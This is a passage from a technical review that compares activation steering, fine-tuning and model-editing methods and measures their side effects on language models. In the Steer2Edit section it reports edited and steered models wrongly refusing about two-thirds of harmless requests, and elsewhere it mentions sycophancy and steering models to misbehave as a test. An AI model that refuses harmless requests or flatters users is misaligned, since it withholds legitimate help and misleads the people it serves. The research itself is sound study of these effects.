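| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| A-PSR (learned steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| FLAS (learned steering) | 1.06 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

On the 2B model, difference-of-means steering, the simplest kind, lost less relevance than any method except prompting, but it also produced the smallest concept gain. It lost 0.84 points of relevance for each point of concept gain, compared with 0.58 for full fine-tuning and 0.28 for LoRA. It had the worst ratio of the three even though this measure should favour a weak intervention. In the curves that Xu and colleagues measured, answer quality held up at low strengths and dropped at higher ones.

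Learned steering did better, though not always. On the 9B model, A-PSR had a much stronger effect than full fine-tuning and lost less than half as much relevance. On the 2B model, FLAS lost about as much relevance as full fine-tuning and had a slightly weaker effect. The fixed prompt orders the model to include the concept whether or not it makes sense, and on the 9B model it lost about thirteen times as much relevance as the prompt written for the concept. A-PSR nearly matched the fixed prompt's effect and lost less than half as much relevance.

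Full fine-tuning scores poorly here, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage in several ways. Yang and colleagues trained it on only 20 concepts because it takes so much compute. Its 2B results cover just 13 of those concepts and its 9B results cover 15, while the results for most other methods cover 50. If the 13 happened to be hard to work into an answer, full fine-tuning would look worse than it is.

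Full fine-tuning also ran at only one setting, eight passes over the training examples, and its effect could not be reduced afterwards. A copy saved after two passes might have had a somewhat weaker effect but lost much less relevance. LoRA and the two prompts had one setting each. For most steering methods, Yang and colleagues tried up to 14 strengths and picked the one with the best overall score on the English prompts, which they acknowledge makes those results somewhat optimistic.

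The training data are another possible cause of the lost relevance. The model that wrote the positive examples was instructed to relate each answer to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", so models fully fine-tuned on those answers may have learned to go off topic. But LoRA was trained on the same kind of answers, and on the 9B model it lost about a third as much relevance for nearly the same concept gain. The data therefore probably don't explain the whole loss, unless the smaller set of concepts explains the rest.

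### Other languages

To test how well each change holds up on unfamiliar prompts, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish without retraining anything. On the 2B model, the concept gain from full fine-tuning fell from 1.17 to 0.88, while the loss of relevance stayed at about 0.69. The gain from difference-of-means steering stayed at 0.31, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency doubled. The pattern was milder on the larger model.

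A constant steering vector adds the same amount to the model's activations on a Korean prompt as on an English one, even where this does more harm to the output. The effect of a weight change depends on the input, so it can weaken when the input is unlike the training prompts. That would explain both results, but it doesn't fit LoRA. LoRA also changes weights, yet its effect was no weaker in the other languages (1.12) than in English (1.08), while its loss of relevance grew from 0.30 to 0.47.

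Testing only in English can understate the side effects of steering. Of the 13 methods with a sizeable overall effect on the 2B model, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English.

### Small datasets

Several older, smaller comparisons favour steering more clearly, and most use very little training data. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) tried to make a chat model more truthful, as measured by TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Full fine-tuning on a small set of correct answers barely improved truthfulness and badly damaged general ability. LoRA preserved more general ability but made the model less truthful. Steering raised truthfulness but somewhat reduced fairness and robustness.

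*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compared its steering method, SKOP, with LoRA at different dataset sizes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. SKOP acts on the query vectors that help determine which earlier tokens each attention head draws on. It improved truthfulness more than LoRA at every dataset size. As the number of examples grew, general performance fell steadily with LoRA but stayed close to the original model's with SKOP.

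LoRA should get better at its task with more data, so a steady loss of general performance suggests that it was fitting narrow examples too closely. A developer with 100 examples has good reason to try steering first. With 100,000 varied examples, it might be better to try fine-tuning first, but none of these experiments tests that. In SteerScope, when Yang and colleagues swapped one random set of 24 examples for another on the 2B model, the overall gain from full fine-tuning varied more than the gain from any other method.

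### Steering a model that someone has already fine-tuned

Developers often steer a model that has already been fine-tuned, and the two changes can interact. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (ICML workshop, 2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues steered pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

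A summary score can hide this. Suppose a model gives stereotyped answers 30% of the time, counter-stereotyped answers 20% of the time and irrelevant answers 50% of the time. Its bias score, the stereotyped share of relevant answers, is 60%. If steering cuts irrelevant answers to 10% and counter-stereotyped answers rise to 60%, the score drops to 33%, even though the model still gives stereotyped answers 30% of the time.

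Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so that steering against one behaviour also affects others. If they are right, a vector with mild side effects on a pretrained model may have worse ones on the chat model built from it, and a developer would need to test the vector on each model.

### Giving fine-tuning a strength dial

Fine-tuning doesn't have to come at a single strength. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger fine-tune two copies of a model, one on answers that show a behaviour and one on answers that show its opposite. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ for the two fine-tuned sets, the direction is the difference between the two weight changes:

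$$w = (\theta_+ - \theta_0) - (\theta_- - \theta_0) = \theta_+ - \theta_-.$$

The developer then uses $\theta_0 + kw$, and can choose any strength $k$ without training again. A negative $k$ pushes towards the opposite behaviour.

The subtraction has the same purpose and weakness as the one in a difference of means. Both copies may learn the layout or typical length of the training answers along with the behaviour, and these effects cancel to the extent that they change the weights in the same way. But if the sycophantic answers (those that tell users what they want to hear) are also longer, $w$ will partly encode length too.

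Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy and, as a test, to make models misbehave. On prompts unlike the training data, it often generalized better than activation steering and produced a stronger effect before general ability declined. When fine-tuning for another task had made models more sycophantic or less likely to refuse harmful requests, the method partly reversed those changes while keeping the gains on the task. The directions may also be useful for monitoring training. Loss of general ability is a coarse measure of side effects, far narrower than SteerScope's eleven measures, but the comparison accounts properly for strength by measuring how much effect each method can achieve before the damage begins.

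### Comparisons at equal effect

An intervention that does nothing has no side effects, so a comparison that measures only side effects will favor it. For example, *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adapted AlphaEdit, an editing method that avoids changing how a model handles a protected set of inputs, to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refuse harmful requests. Average performance on ordinary tasks fell only from 35.5% to 35.0%, but refusals under attack rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%.

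Sun and colleagues propose an edit that uses the same formula as embedded steering, $W + a\,d\,d^\top W$ with steering direction $d$, but gives each attention head and each feed-forward neuron its own strength $a$. The strength depends on how closely the component's average output aligns with $d$. It is zero for weakly aligned components and negative for those whose output points the opposite way. On the same Llama model, the edit raised refusals under attack to 88.1%, but the model also wrongly refused 66.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. Ordinary steering with a similar rate of wrong refusals, 65.8%, refused only 60.5% of attacks, so the edit was clearly better at resisting attacks when the two were matched on that side effect. However, the edit also cut performance on ordinary tasks to 28.0%. On a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, the version that refused the most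 attacks cut task performance from 51.8% to 35.7%.

The same paper has one of the few tests that plot full fine-tuning and steering on the same chart of effect against side effects. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on the examples used to build the steering vectors, keeping only those that showed the desired behaviour. Full fine-tuning increased refusals, but models often refused harmless requests too, and task performance dropped sharply, most of all in a Mistral model. When the goal was shorter reasoning, full fine-tuning did about as well as steering. Overall, they describe its trade-off between effect and side effects as similar to steering's. LoRA at rank 1 hardly changed anything, so we can learn little from its small side effects. The tests deliberately used small datasets, on which full fine-tuning is weakest.

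Xu and colleagues come closest to isolating the form of the change, because they trained their steering vector, LoRA addition and single-matrix change with the same objective. On ten AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 9B, concept scores under ordinary training were nearly equal, at 1.70 for the vector, 1.76 for LoRA and 1.66 for the matrix. The overall scores, which also reflect relevance and fluency, were 1.45, 1.52 and 1.45. A difference-of-means vector, which is not trained, scored 1.06. On this model, training the intervention mattered much more than whether it was applied to the weights or the activations. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the trained vector scored higher, at 1.58 against 1.32 for LoRA and 1.13 for the matrix.

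Researchers can also compare methods by holding side effects fixed and measuring how much effect each method achieves. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for steering alone, on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours. For each behaviour, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect among those that kept losses on three knowledge and reasoning tests within a set limit, then checked the choice on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings kept their effect and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. The check is strict because the lower end of a 95% confidence interval has to stay within the limit, which is hard to show for a 1-point limit with no more than 1,500 questions per test. Still, two methods that match on the questions used for tuning may not match on others.

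By this standard, SteerScope's comparison of steering with prompting is fair, because its steering curves cover a wide range of strengths. Its comparison of full fine-tuning with difference-of-means steering is unfair, because one method had nearly four times the effect of the other on the smaller model. LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly equal effects on the larger model, but their concepts differed. Xu and colleagues match effect, data and objective, but they change the weights of only one matrix and measure only two side effects.

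The fair comparisons suggest that on small datasets, a small trained change, whether a LoRA addition or a learned vector, often does less damage than retraining every weight. They don't support the claim that steering has milder side effects than training in general. A better test would be to save copies of the fully fine-tuned model throughout training, or scale its weight change as Fierro and Roger do, and run all eleven of SteerScope's measures on each version. This would measure only the size of the side effects. Comparing their predictability would also require forecasts for every method, and Ong and colleagues have made them only for steering.

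## What happens as factual edits accumulate

The experiments on steering and fine-tuning described so far mostly give a model one new behaviour and then measure it. Model editing has to work repeatedly, because thousands of facts go out of date. Each ROME or MEMIT edit slightly shifts other facts, and these shifts can accumulate. Early experiments found that these methods eventually ruined the model, and that fine-tuned models lost their edits even faster. Work since 2025 has shown that much of fine-tuning's poor results came from how researchers had run it.

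### How researchers score an edit

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer for the location of the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, use three standard scores to evaluate such an edit. The *efficacy score* counts the edit as a success if the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle" on the prompt used for the edit. The *paraphrase score* applies the same test to a different prompt about the same fact. The *neighbourhood score* tests whether the model still gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris" for other subjects that share the old answer, such as another Seattle landmark. To measure general ability, researchers run ordinary benchmarks before and after editing.

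The efficacy score compares only two answers. If "Paris" has a probability of 2% and "Seattle" 1%, the edit passes, although the model will almost certainly write something else. Success can also depend on how the prompt is phrased. Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to answer 1904 when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but the model still completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. About 70% of their successful question-and-answer edits failed when they turned the question into a sentence to complete.

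Longer edits have a similar problem. *FABLE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested UnKE, a method that stores whole passages in a model, on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The edited model recited the passages almost word for word, scoring 93 out of 100 for overlap with the target text, but it scored 27 on questions about single facts in the same passages.

The paraphrase score often doesn't test rewording. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, point out that CounterFact, one of the two main datasets of test edits, keeps the original prompt and puts unrelated text in front of it. A model can fail because of the added text, even if it would answer a real paraphrase correctly.

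The neighbourhood score is the most misleading of the three because it measures effects on other subjects, while most of the damage is to the edited subject. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to edit one fact about a subject, then asked about a different fact about the same subject. On three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the edited answer was more probable than the correct one in 70–75% of cases, up from 2–6% before editing. When they asked the original question about a different subject, the figure was 18–21%, up from 10–16%.

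MEMIT takes its keys from the last token of the subject's name, which helps explain this. In most language models, the text after a token can't affect that token's activations, so "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" produce the same key. The edited matrix then returns the same new value for both.

### A new brother for Prince

An edit to one fact should also change some others. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of such consequences. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then name Prince as Carminowe's sibling. It should also mention Carminowe when asked about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. But it should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister,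 and its answer about Prince's mother shouldn't change.

The question about Carminowe is hard for ROME because the edit changes what one matrix returns for Prince's key. Carminowe has a different key, and the edit does not store the reverse fact under that key.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions that the model could already answer from facts it knew. On GPT-2 XL, ROME got 26.5% of the logical consequences of the edits right, and only 37.6% of the tested facts that should have stayed the same did. Well-known subjects were harder, probably because more facts depend on them. On GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

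Most of the failures were new errors. In 200 failed answers from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model edited with ROME, the model repeated the old answer in 20.5%, wrote something like "unknown" in 45%, and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. A developer who tests only the edited fact and a few neighbours would miss all of these.

Writing the new fact into the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. On LLaMA, it scored an average of 29 percentage points higher than ROME. The models could evidently infer many of the fact's consequences when it was in the prompt.

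### From gradual decline to collapse

RippleEdits makes one edit at a time. Gupta and colleagues used ROME to make up to 1,000 edits in a row on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion parameters and are now very old. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the neighbourhood score fell, the model lost some of its earlier edits, and its scores on four language tests gradually fell. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the sample of facts, a single edit made the model lose its earlier edits and fail the language tests, and new edits no longer succeeded reliably.

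Gupta and colleagues call an edit that makes the model collapse suddenly a *disabling edit*. The same edit ruined the model when they made it first, and it moved the weights about 400 times as far as an ordinary edit. So the sudden collapse came from particular facts that ROME couldn't write safely, while the gradual decline came from the accumulation of edits. With MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, the model lasted for about 1,400 edits made one at a time. The edit that finally broke it was harmless when made first.

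Their explanation is that layers trained together depend on each other, so later layers can no longer use the output of a layer that has drifted too far. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account. It links general ability to the directions along which a weight matrix stretches its input most, and finds that repeated edits disrupt these directions as the model declines. Protecting those directions preserved much of the models' general ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

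Other recent methods also last much longer than ROME. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only selected vectors that a model looks up for short sequences of tokens, and kept over 96% of the average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. But the number of edits a method can make before the model breaks down depends on how much text each edit contains. MOSE, introduced in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), preserved an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's abilities through a long series of short CounterFact edits. When *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE with passage-length edits on Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on three language tests fell to nearly zero by 500 edits. With two other editors, it fell that far within 100. Each test offers two choices, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score near zero suggests that the edited models had stopped giving usable answers.

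### Thousands of edits at once

Developers can also collect edits and apply them together, which MEMIT's formula allows. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, applied up to 10,000 edits at once to Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They also measured the share of other answers about an edited subject that stayed the same, which the neighbourhood score leaves out. The table shows their results for Llama 2, in percent.

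| Edits made at once | MEMIT: edits that worked | MEMIT: other answers unchanged | AlphaEdit: edits that worked | AlphaEdit: other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2 | 52.8 | 98.0 | 74.4 |
| 100 | 93.2 | 30.0 | 97.6 | 64.9 |
| 1,000 | 78.7 | 27.2 | 94.0 | 35.0 |
| 10,000 | 38.1 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 2.0 |

Even a single MEMIT edit changed nearly half of the other answers about its subject. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing facts, did better than MEMIT up to 1,000 edits but failed more completely after that. Thousands of edits with either method also made models much worse at school mathematics and at judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another.

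Liu and colleagues propose a rival method that leaves the weights unchanged. When a prompt names an edited subject, a small trained network replaces that subject's activation as the model runs. All other prompts run on the original model, which limits side effects more firmly than a penalty in a formula could, though this protection depends on the name matching. At 10,000 edits, 97.9% of the edits worked on Llama 2 and 73.7% of the other answers stayed the same, with almost no loss of general ability. On Mistral, the share of unchanged answers was only 50.4%.

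### Fine-tuning with ordinary epochs

Until recently, such experiments used fine-tuning mainly as a weak baseline. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the same layer that ROME edits, limiting how much the weights could change, and the model soon lost all but a few of its earlier edits.

Yang, Tang and colleagues blame the training procedure. Editing researchers usually trained a model on one fact until it had learned that fact, then moved on to the next and never went back. Ordinary fine-tuning makes several passes, or *epochs*, over the whole dataset and changes the weights a little for each small batch of examples. If learning one fact disturbs another, the next pass can repair the damage.

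To test this, they taught Llama 3 8B 1,000 facts in five groups of 200. When they trained on one fact at a time, the model finished knowing 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. When they trained in epochs, making repeated passes through all the facts, it learned 97–99% of every group. They then compared the two procedures on four existing fine-tuning methods and three models, still updating the weights after each example. Switching to epochs raised the success rate of one method, FT-M, from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama 3 and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral 7B. Two of the four methods barely improved, one because it trains on only the last token of each answer and the other because it changes too few weights.

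General ability was still poor at this stage. The Llama model edited with FT-M averaged 39.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the original. Averaging over batches of examples made the updates steadier and recovered much of the lost performance.

To choose where to train, Yang, Tang and colleagues tried five sets of weights in every layer, 160 locations in Llama alone. Almost any location could store the facts, but training larger sets worked better on paraphrases and did more damage. They generally recommend training the output matrix of a feed-forward block in a later layer, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. In Llama 3 8B, this is under 1% of the model's weights. The resulting method is LocFT-BF, for "localized fine-tuning, breadth-first".

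The next table shows results after 3,000 edits from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. The first number in each cell is the percentage of edits that worked, and the second is the average score on the five benchmarks. UltraEdit, like MEMIT and AlphaEdit, calculates its weight changes with linear algebra.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – / 57.3 | – / 44.8 | – / 58.5 |
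| MEMIT | 26.2 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 16.3 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 55.9 | 40.4 / 44.2 | 40.1 / 59.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 59.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 98.5 / 40.4 | 96.4 / 16.1 | 99.2 / 59.1 |

LocFT-BF also worked at a much larger scale. Yang, Tang and colleagues used it to make 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5 72B, and 99.8% of the edits worked on the original prompts and 57.6% on paraphrases. The model's benchmark average fell only slightly, from 64.8% to 62.5%. The general ability of two smaller models edited with UltraEdit dropped sharply after 20,000 edits.

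### Are calculated edits safer?

These results are evidence against the claim that calculated edits are inherently safer than trained ones. AlphaEdit guarantees that an edited layer's output hardly changes for the facts it protects, but it ruined two of the three models. LocFT-BF has no such guarantee and did little damage to any of them. UltraEdit also did little damage, but fewer than half of its edits worked.

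Full fine-tuning badly damaged Llama and Mistral even with ordinary epochs, although it scored highest of these methods on paraphrases, at 85–88% on all three models. For general ability, restricting where the model is changed seems to matter more than whether a formula or an optimiser produces the change.

LocFT-BF had an advantage in the comparison because it trained on all the facts together, over repeated passes. To add a fact later, a developer would have to keep the earlier edits and train on them again, or risk the same forgetting as before. Yang, Tang and colleagues also replaced the usual test of unrelated facts with their five benchmarks. These cover general ability better, but they don't test whether editing one fact about a person changed other facts about that person, where MEMIT did so much harm.

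Poor settings may also have harmed calculated edits. Ye and colleagues found that most methods related to MEMIT used the same very high learning rate to optimise the new fact's value, which produced activations far larger than normal for the model. Lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.01 brought the activations back to normal. On Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made MEMIT perform better than a version with three sets of extra constraints meant to stop it applying the new answer too widely.

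Calculated edits are still more predictable than LocFT-BF inside the edited layer, because a developer can work out the spillover there in advance. With LocFT-BF, the developer knows beforehand only which matrix will change.

### Paraphrases in a diffusion model

Calculated edits did better in a test on a masked diffusion model, a different kind of language model. Such a model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) adapted MEMIT to LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. LLaDA's average score on six general tests was 76.3% before editing, 76.2% after 500 simultaneous edits and 76.8% after 2,000.

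Park and Jo also fine-tuned LLaDA on the same 500 facts, with the best limit they could find on how far the weights could move. This left general ability at 76.2%, the same as MEMIT. Fine-tuning succeeded on more of the original prompts than MEMIT (99% versus 91%) but on fewer of the paraphrases (28% versus 56%).

Part of that gap may come from the training examples. The facts came from CounterFact, whose "paraphrases" put unrelated text before the prompt, and MEMIT normally makes its edits using prompts with random text added in a similar way. When Yang, Tang and colleagues added random text to LocFT-BF's training prompts too, its paraphrase score on Qwen2.5 7B rose from 11.8% to 44.9%, with almost no change in general ability. LocFT-BF then beat both MEMIT and AlphaEdit on all three models they tested.

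The diffusion model also often failed on longer answers, which CounterFact rarely tests because nearly all of its answers are one token long. On another dataset, MEMIT succeeded on 92% of one-token answers but only 27% of four-token answers. It had fitted each edit to a blank answer, and filling in one correct token could make the model get the others wrong. Park and Jo fixed much of this by also fitting the edit to partly filled answers, which raised success on four-token answers to 73%.

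### Letting the model work out the consequences

Even when an edited model handles paraphrases better, it still doesn't infer what follows from the edited fact, such as that Carminowe has a brother. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues argued that no editing method can guarantee such consequences from the edited fact alone. Infinitely many possible models would complete "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris", and they could differ in everything else. Choices such as the layer and the learning rate determine which of these models the developer gets.

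They suggest relying on the model's ability to reason instead. Suppose someone asks which language people speak in the Space Needle's city. If we write each relation as a function, the edit sets

$$\varphi_{\text{city}}(\text{Space Needle}) = \text{Paris},$$

and the model already knows that $\varphi_{\text{language}}(\text{Paris})$ is French. It can answer by applying one function and then the other, so the edit doesn't have to store the answer to the combined question. Older tests made this difficult because they usually asked the model to complete a sentence immediately, with no room to work through the steps.

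Ye and colleagues edited four chat models with older methods and asked two-step questions as an ordinary user would. A judge model scored how well the answers agreed with the new fact, from 0 to 100. On Qwen3.5 9B, the score was 6.4 before editing, 65.8 with ROME, 60.8 with MEMIT and 49.6 with fine-tuning. With ROME, 57% of answers got full marks and 24% got none. MEMIT's scores rose with the model's general ability, from 47 on the weakest to about 60 on the strongest, so the same edit may carry through better to questions that depend on the new fact in a more capable model.

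However, a model that reasons from its edited facts may carry accidental changes into its conclusions as well as intended ones. In sentence-completion tests on the same Qwen model, ROME made the new answer more probable than the correct one for 67% of questions on a different fact about the same subject.

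## Measuring and forecasting the side effects of steering

Unlike a factual edit, a steering vector adds the same amount to the model's activations on every input. But the later layers process that addition differently depending on the prompt, so its effect varies and is sometimes the opposite of what the developer wanted.

### Steering that backfires

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built difference-of-means vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a single behaviour, on chat models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each question, they measured the gap between the model's raw scores, or *logits*, for the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that doesn't. Steering is meant to widen this gap, but for several behaviours it narrowed it on almost half the questions.

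An average can hide the questions on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. If steering widens the gap by 2 on two questions and narrows it by 1 on a third, the average effect is +1, and a developer who looks only at the average would call the vector a success.

Irrelevant details of the questions explain some of the failures. Tan and colleagues balanced the examples so that the behaviour matched "Yes" as often as "No", and option A as often as option B. Even so, some vectors worked much better when the desired answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". The two models tended to respond well to steering on the same datasets, so the failures seem to depend more on the behaviours and questions than on the model. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked when the instructions changed, but less strongly on average. They carried over best when the unsteered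 model already behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. This limits their usefulness, because developers mostly want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on 36 of these behaviours with the 7-billion-parameter model. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. A difference-of-means vector is the average of many differences, one for each pair of examples. They found that vectors had larger effects and backfired less often when these differences pointed roughly along the average, which a developer can check before steering. For example, (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. The differences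 (2, 3) and (0, −3) average to (1, 0), but their cosine similarities with it are only 0.55 and 0. Vectors also had larger effects and backfired less often when the two sets of activations overlapped little along them.

Both experiments used multiple-choice questions and older models, and a narrower gap doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. In free-form answers, most behaviours can be steered at least on average. Ong and colleagues tried to steer 67 behaviours on three newer models, and 47 to 52 of the behaviours passed their test. To pass, steering had to move the behaviour in the right direction in at least one kind of conversation and never significantly in the wrong direction. The other 15 to 20 failed, so a developer has to confirm that a vector works before measuring its side effects.

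### Sixty-seven behaviours, measured against each other

In August 2026, Ong and colleagues published the most complete map of steering side effects so far. It covers Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), with behaviours ranging from empathy and humour to making minimal code changes and detecting harmful intent.

For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. They found the widest range of steering strengths, from negative to positive, at which the model still wrote coherent text. They tested five strengths from this range on 96 prompts, 16 from each of six kinds of conversation, sampling four answers per prompt at each strength. This produced 1,920 answers for each steering vector and about 128,000 for each model. A separate judge model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours,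 nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4.

The last step was to fit a straight line to each prompt's scores at the five strengths. If the line for empathy rises from 2.0 at the lowest strength of a brevity vector to 2.4 at the highest, the side effect on empathy is +0.4. Averaging these effects over all prompts gives a *cross-effect matrix*, with one row for each steered behaviour and one column for each measured behaviour.

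After correcting for the thousands of comparisons, Ong and colleagues found a significant side effect in 33% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. A typical vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. Most changes were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few were large. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards clearer explanations of refusals raised *initiative* (volunteering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points.

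Some vectors had many more side effects than others. On the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9. The percentages also depend on which behaviours were measured. Initiative, examples, practice exercises and several others on the list are all ways of saying more, and a list of less closely related behaviours might have shown fewer side effects.

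One pattern explained about 64% of the variation in each matrix. It ranges from answers that give examples, explain the background and offer next steps to answers that are short and punchy. Many vectors with quite different labels shifted the model's answers along this range, so a developer who steers towards almost anything should check whether answers have become more or less elaborate.

The judge could have produced this pattern by giving long answers higher scores for everything. To test this, Ong and colleagues estimated how length affects the judge's scores on unsteered text and removed that effect from every score. One pattern still explained more than 70% of the variation. In unsteered answers, the strongest pattern among the 67 scores explained only about 10%, so steering itself seems to make these behaviours change together.

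Even so, the pattern predicts individual side effects poorly. It accounts for most of the total change because the largest effects follow it, but about half of the significant side effects were mostly due to other factors. In the two Gemma models, these included most of the side effects on safety-related behaviours.

The measurements are repeatable. When Ong and colleagues split the prompts in half and built a matrix from each half, the two versions ranked the side effects similarly, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. A second judge from another company's model family agreed closely with the first. However, when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the ratings met the preset threshold for agreement on only four. The researcher had produced these ratings by correcting a language model's drafts. The matrix therefore reliably records what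 these judges detect, but it is less certain how well it reflects what a user would notice.

### Opposite effects in opposite directions

Side effects are often asymmetric. Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose its uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, and nearly all of those still did when Ong and colleagues retested them more strictly.

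This is a problem for the usual shortcut, which is to compare steering directions. The *cosine similarity* of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the directions for thoroughness and uncertainty have a cosine of 0.6, a developer might expect each to strengthen the other. But any similarity score $f$ gives the same result whichever vector comes first:

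$$f(v_{\text{thorough}}, v_{\text{uncertain}}) = f(v_{\text{uncertain}}, v_{\text{thorough}}).$$

The score therefore has to predict the same sign for both side effects. When the true signs are opposite, one prediction must be wrong, no matter how the score is designed.

Asymmetry only partly explains why similarity does badly, though. If a fifth of these pairs have opposite signs, a perfect symmetric score would still get 90% of the signs right across all of them. Cosine similarity fell far short of what a symmetric score could do, explaining at most 19% of the variation in side effects. The best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. Which version was best varied by model, so a developer wouldn't have known which to use without measuring the side effects first.

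### A forecast made from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues replace the similarity score with one that treats the steered and the measured behaviour differently. Their method never runs the steered model. It has four steps:

1. Collect between 1,300 and 2,000 ordinary answers from the unsteered model. For each, record the activations at the layer where the steering vector would enter and at a second layer four or five layers later, and have the judge score all 67 behaviours.
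2. For each behaviour $j$, fit a *probe* $r_j$, a vector whose dot product with the later activation predicts the judge's score. The probe measures how much of the behaviour an activation contains.
3. Fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. Ong and colleagues call this the *propagation map*, and it approximates what the layers in between do to an activation.
4. For a steering vector $v_i$, calculate where the map sends it, and take the dot product with each probe:

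$$\text{forecast}_{ij} = (Wv_i)\cdot r_j.$$

A positive result means that steering behaviour $i$ should increase behaviour $j$, and a larger number means a larger expected effect.

A small example shows how this formula can produce opposite signs. Suppose activations have two numbers, and the steering directions are $v_T = (0.8, 0.6)$ for thoroughness and $v_U = (0, 1)$ for disclosing uncertainty. Their cosine similarity is 0.6. Let the map and the probes be

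$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_T = (1, 0.5), \qquad r_U = (0, 1).$$

The map sends $v_T$ to (0.2, 1) and $v_U$ to (−1, 1). The forecasts are then

$$(Wv_T)\cdot r_U = 1, \qquad (Wv_U)\cdot r_T = -1 + 0.5 = -0.5.$$

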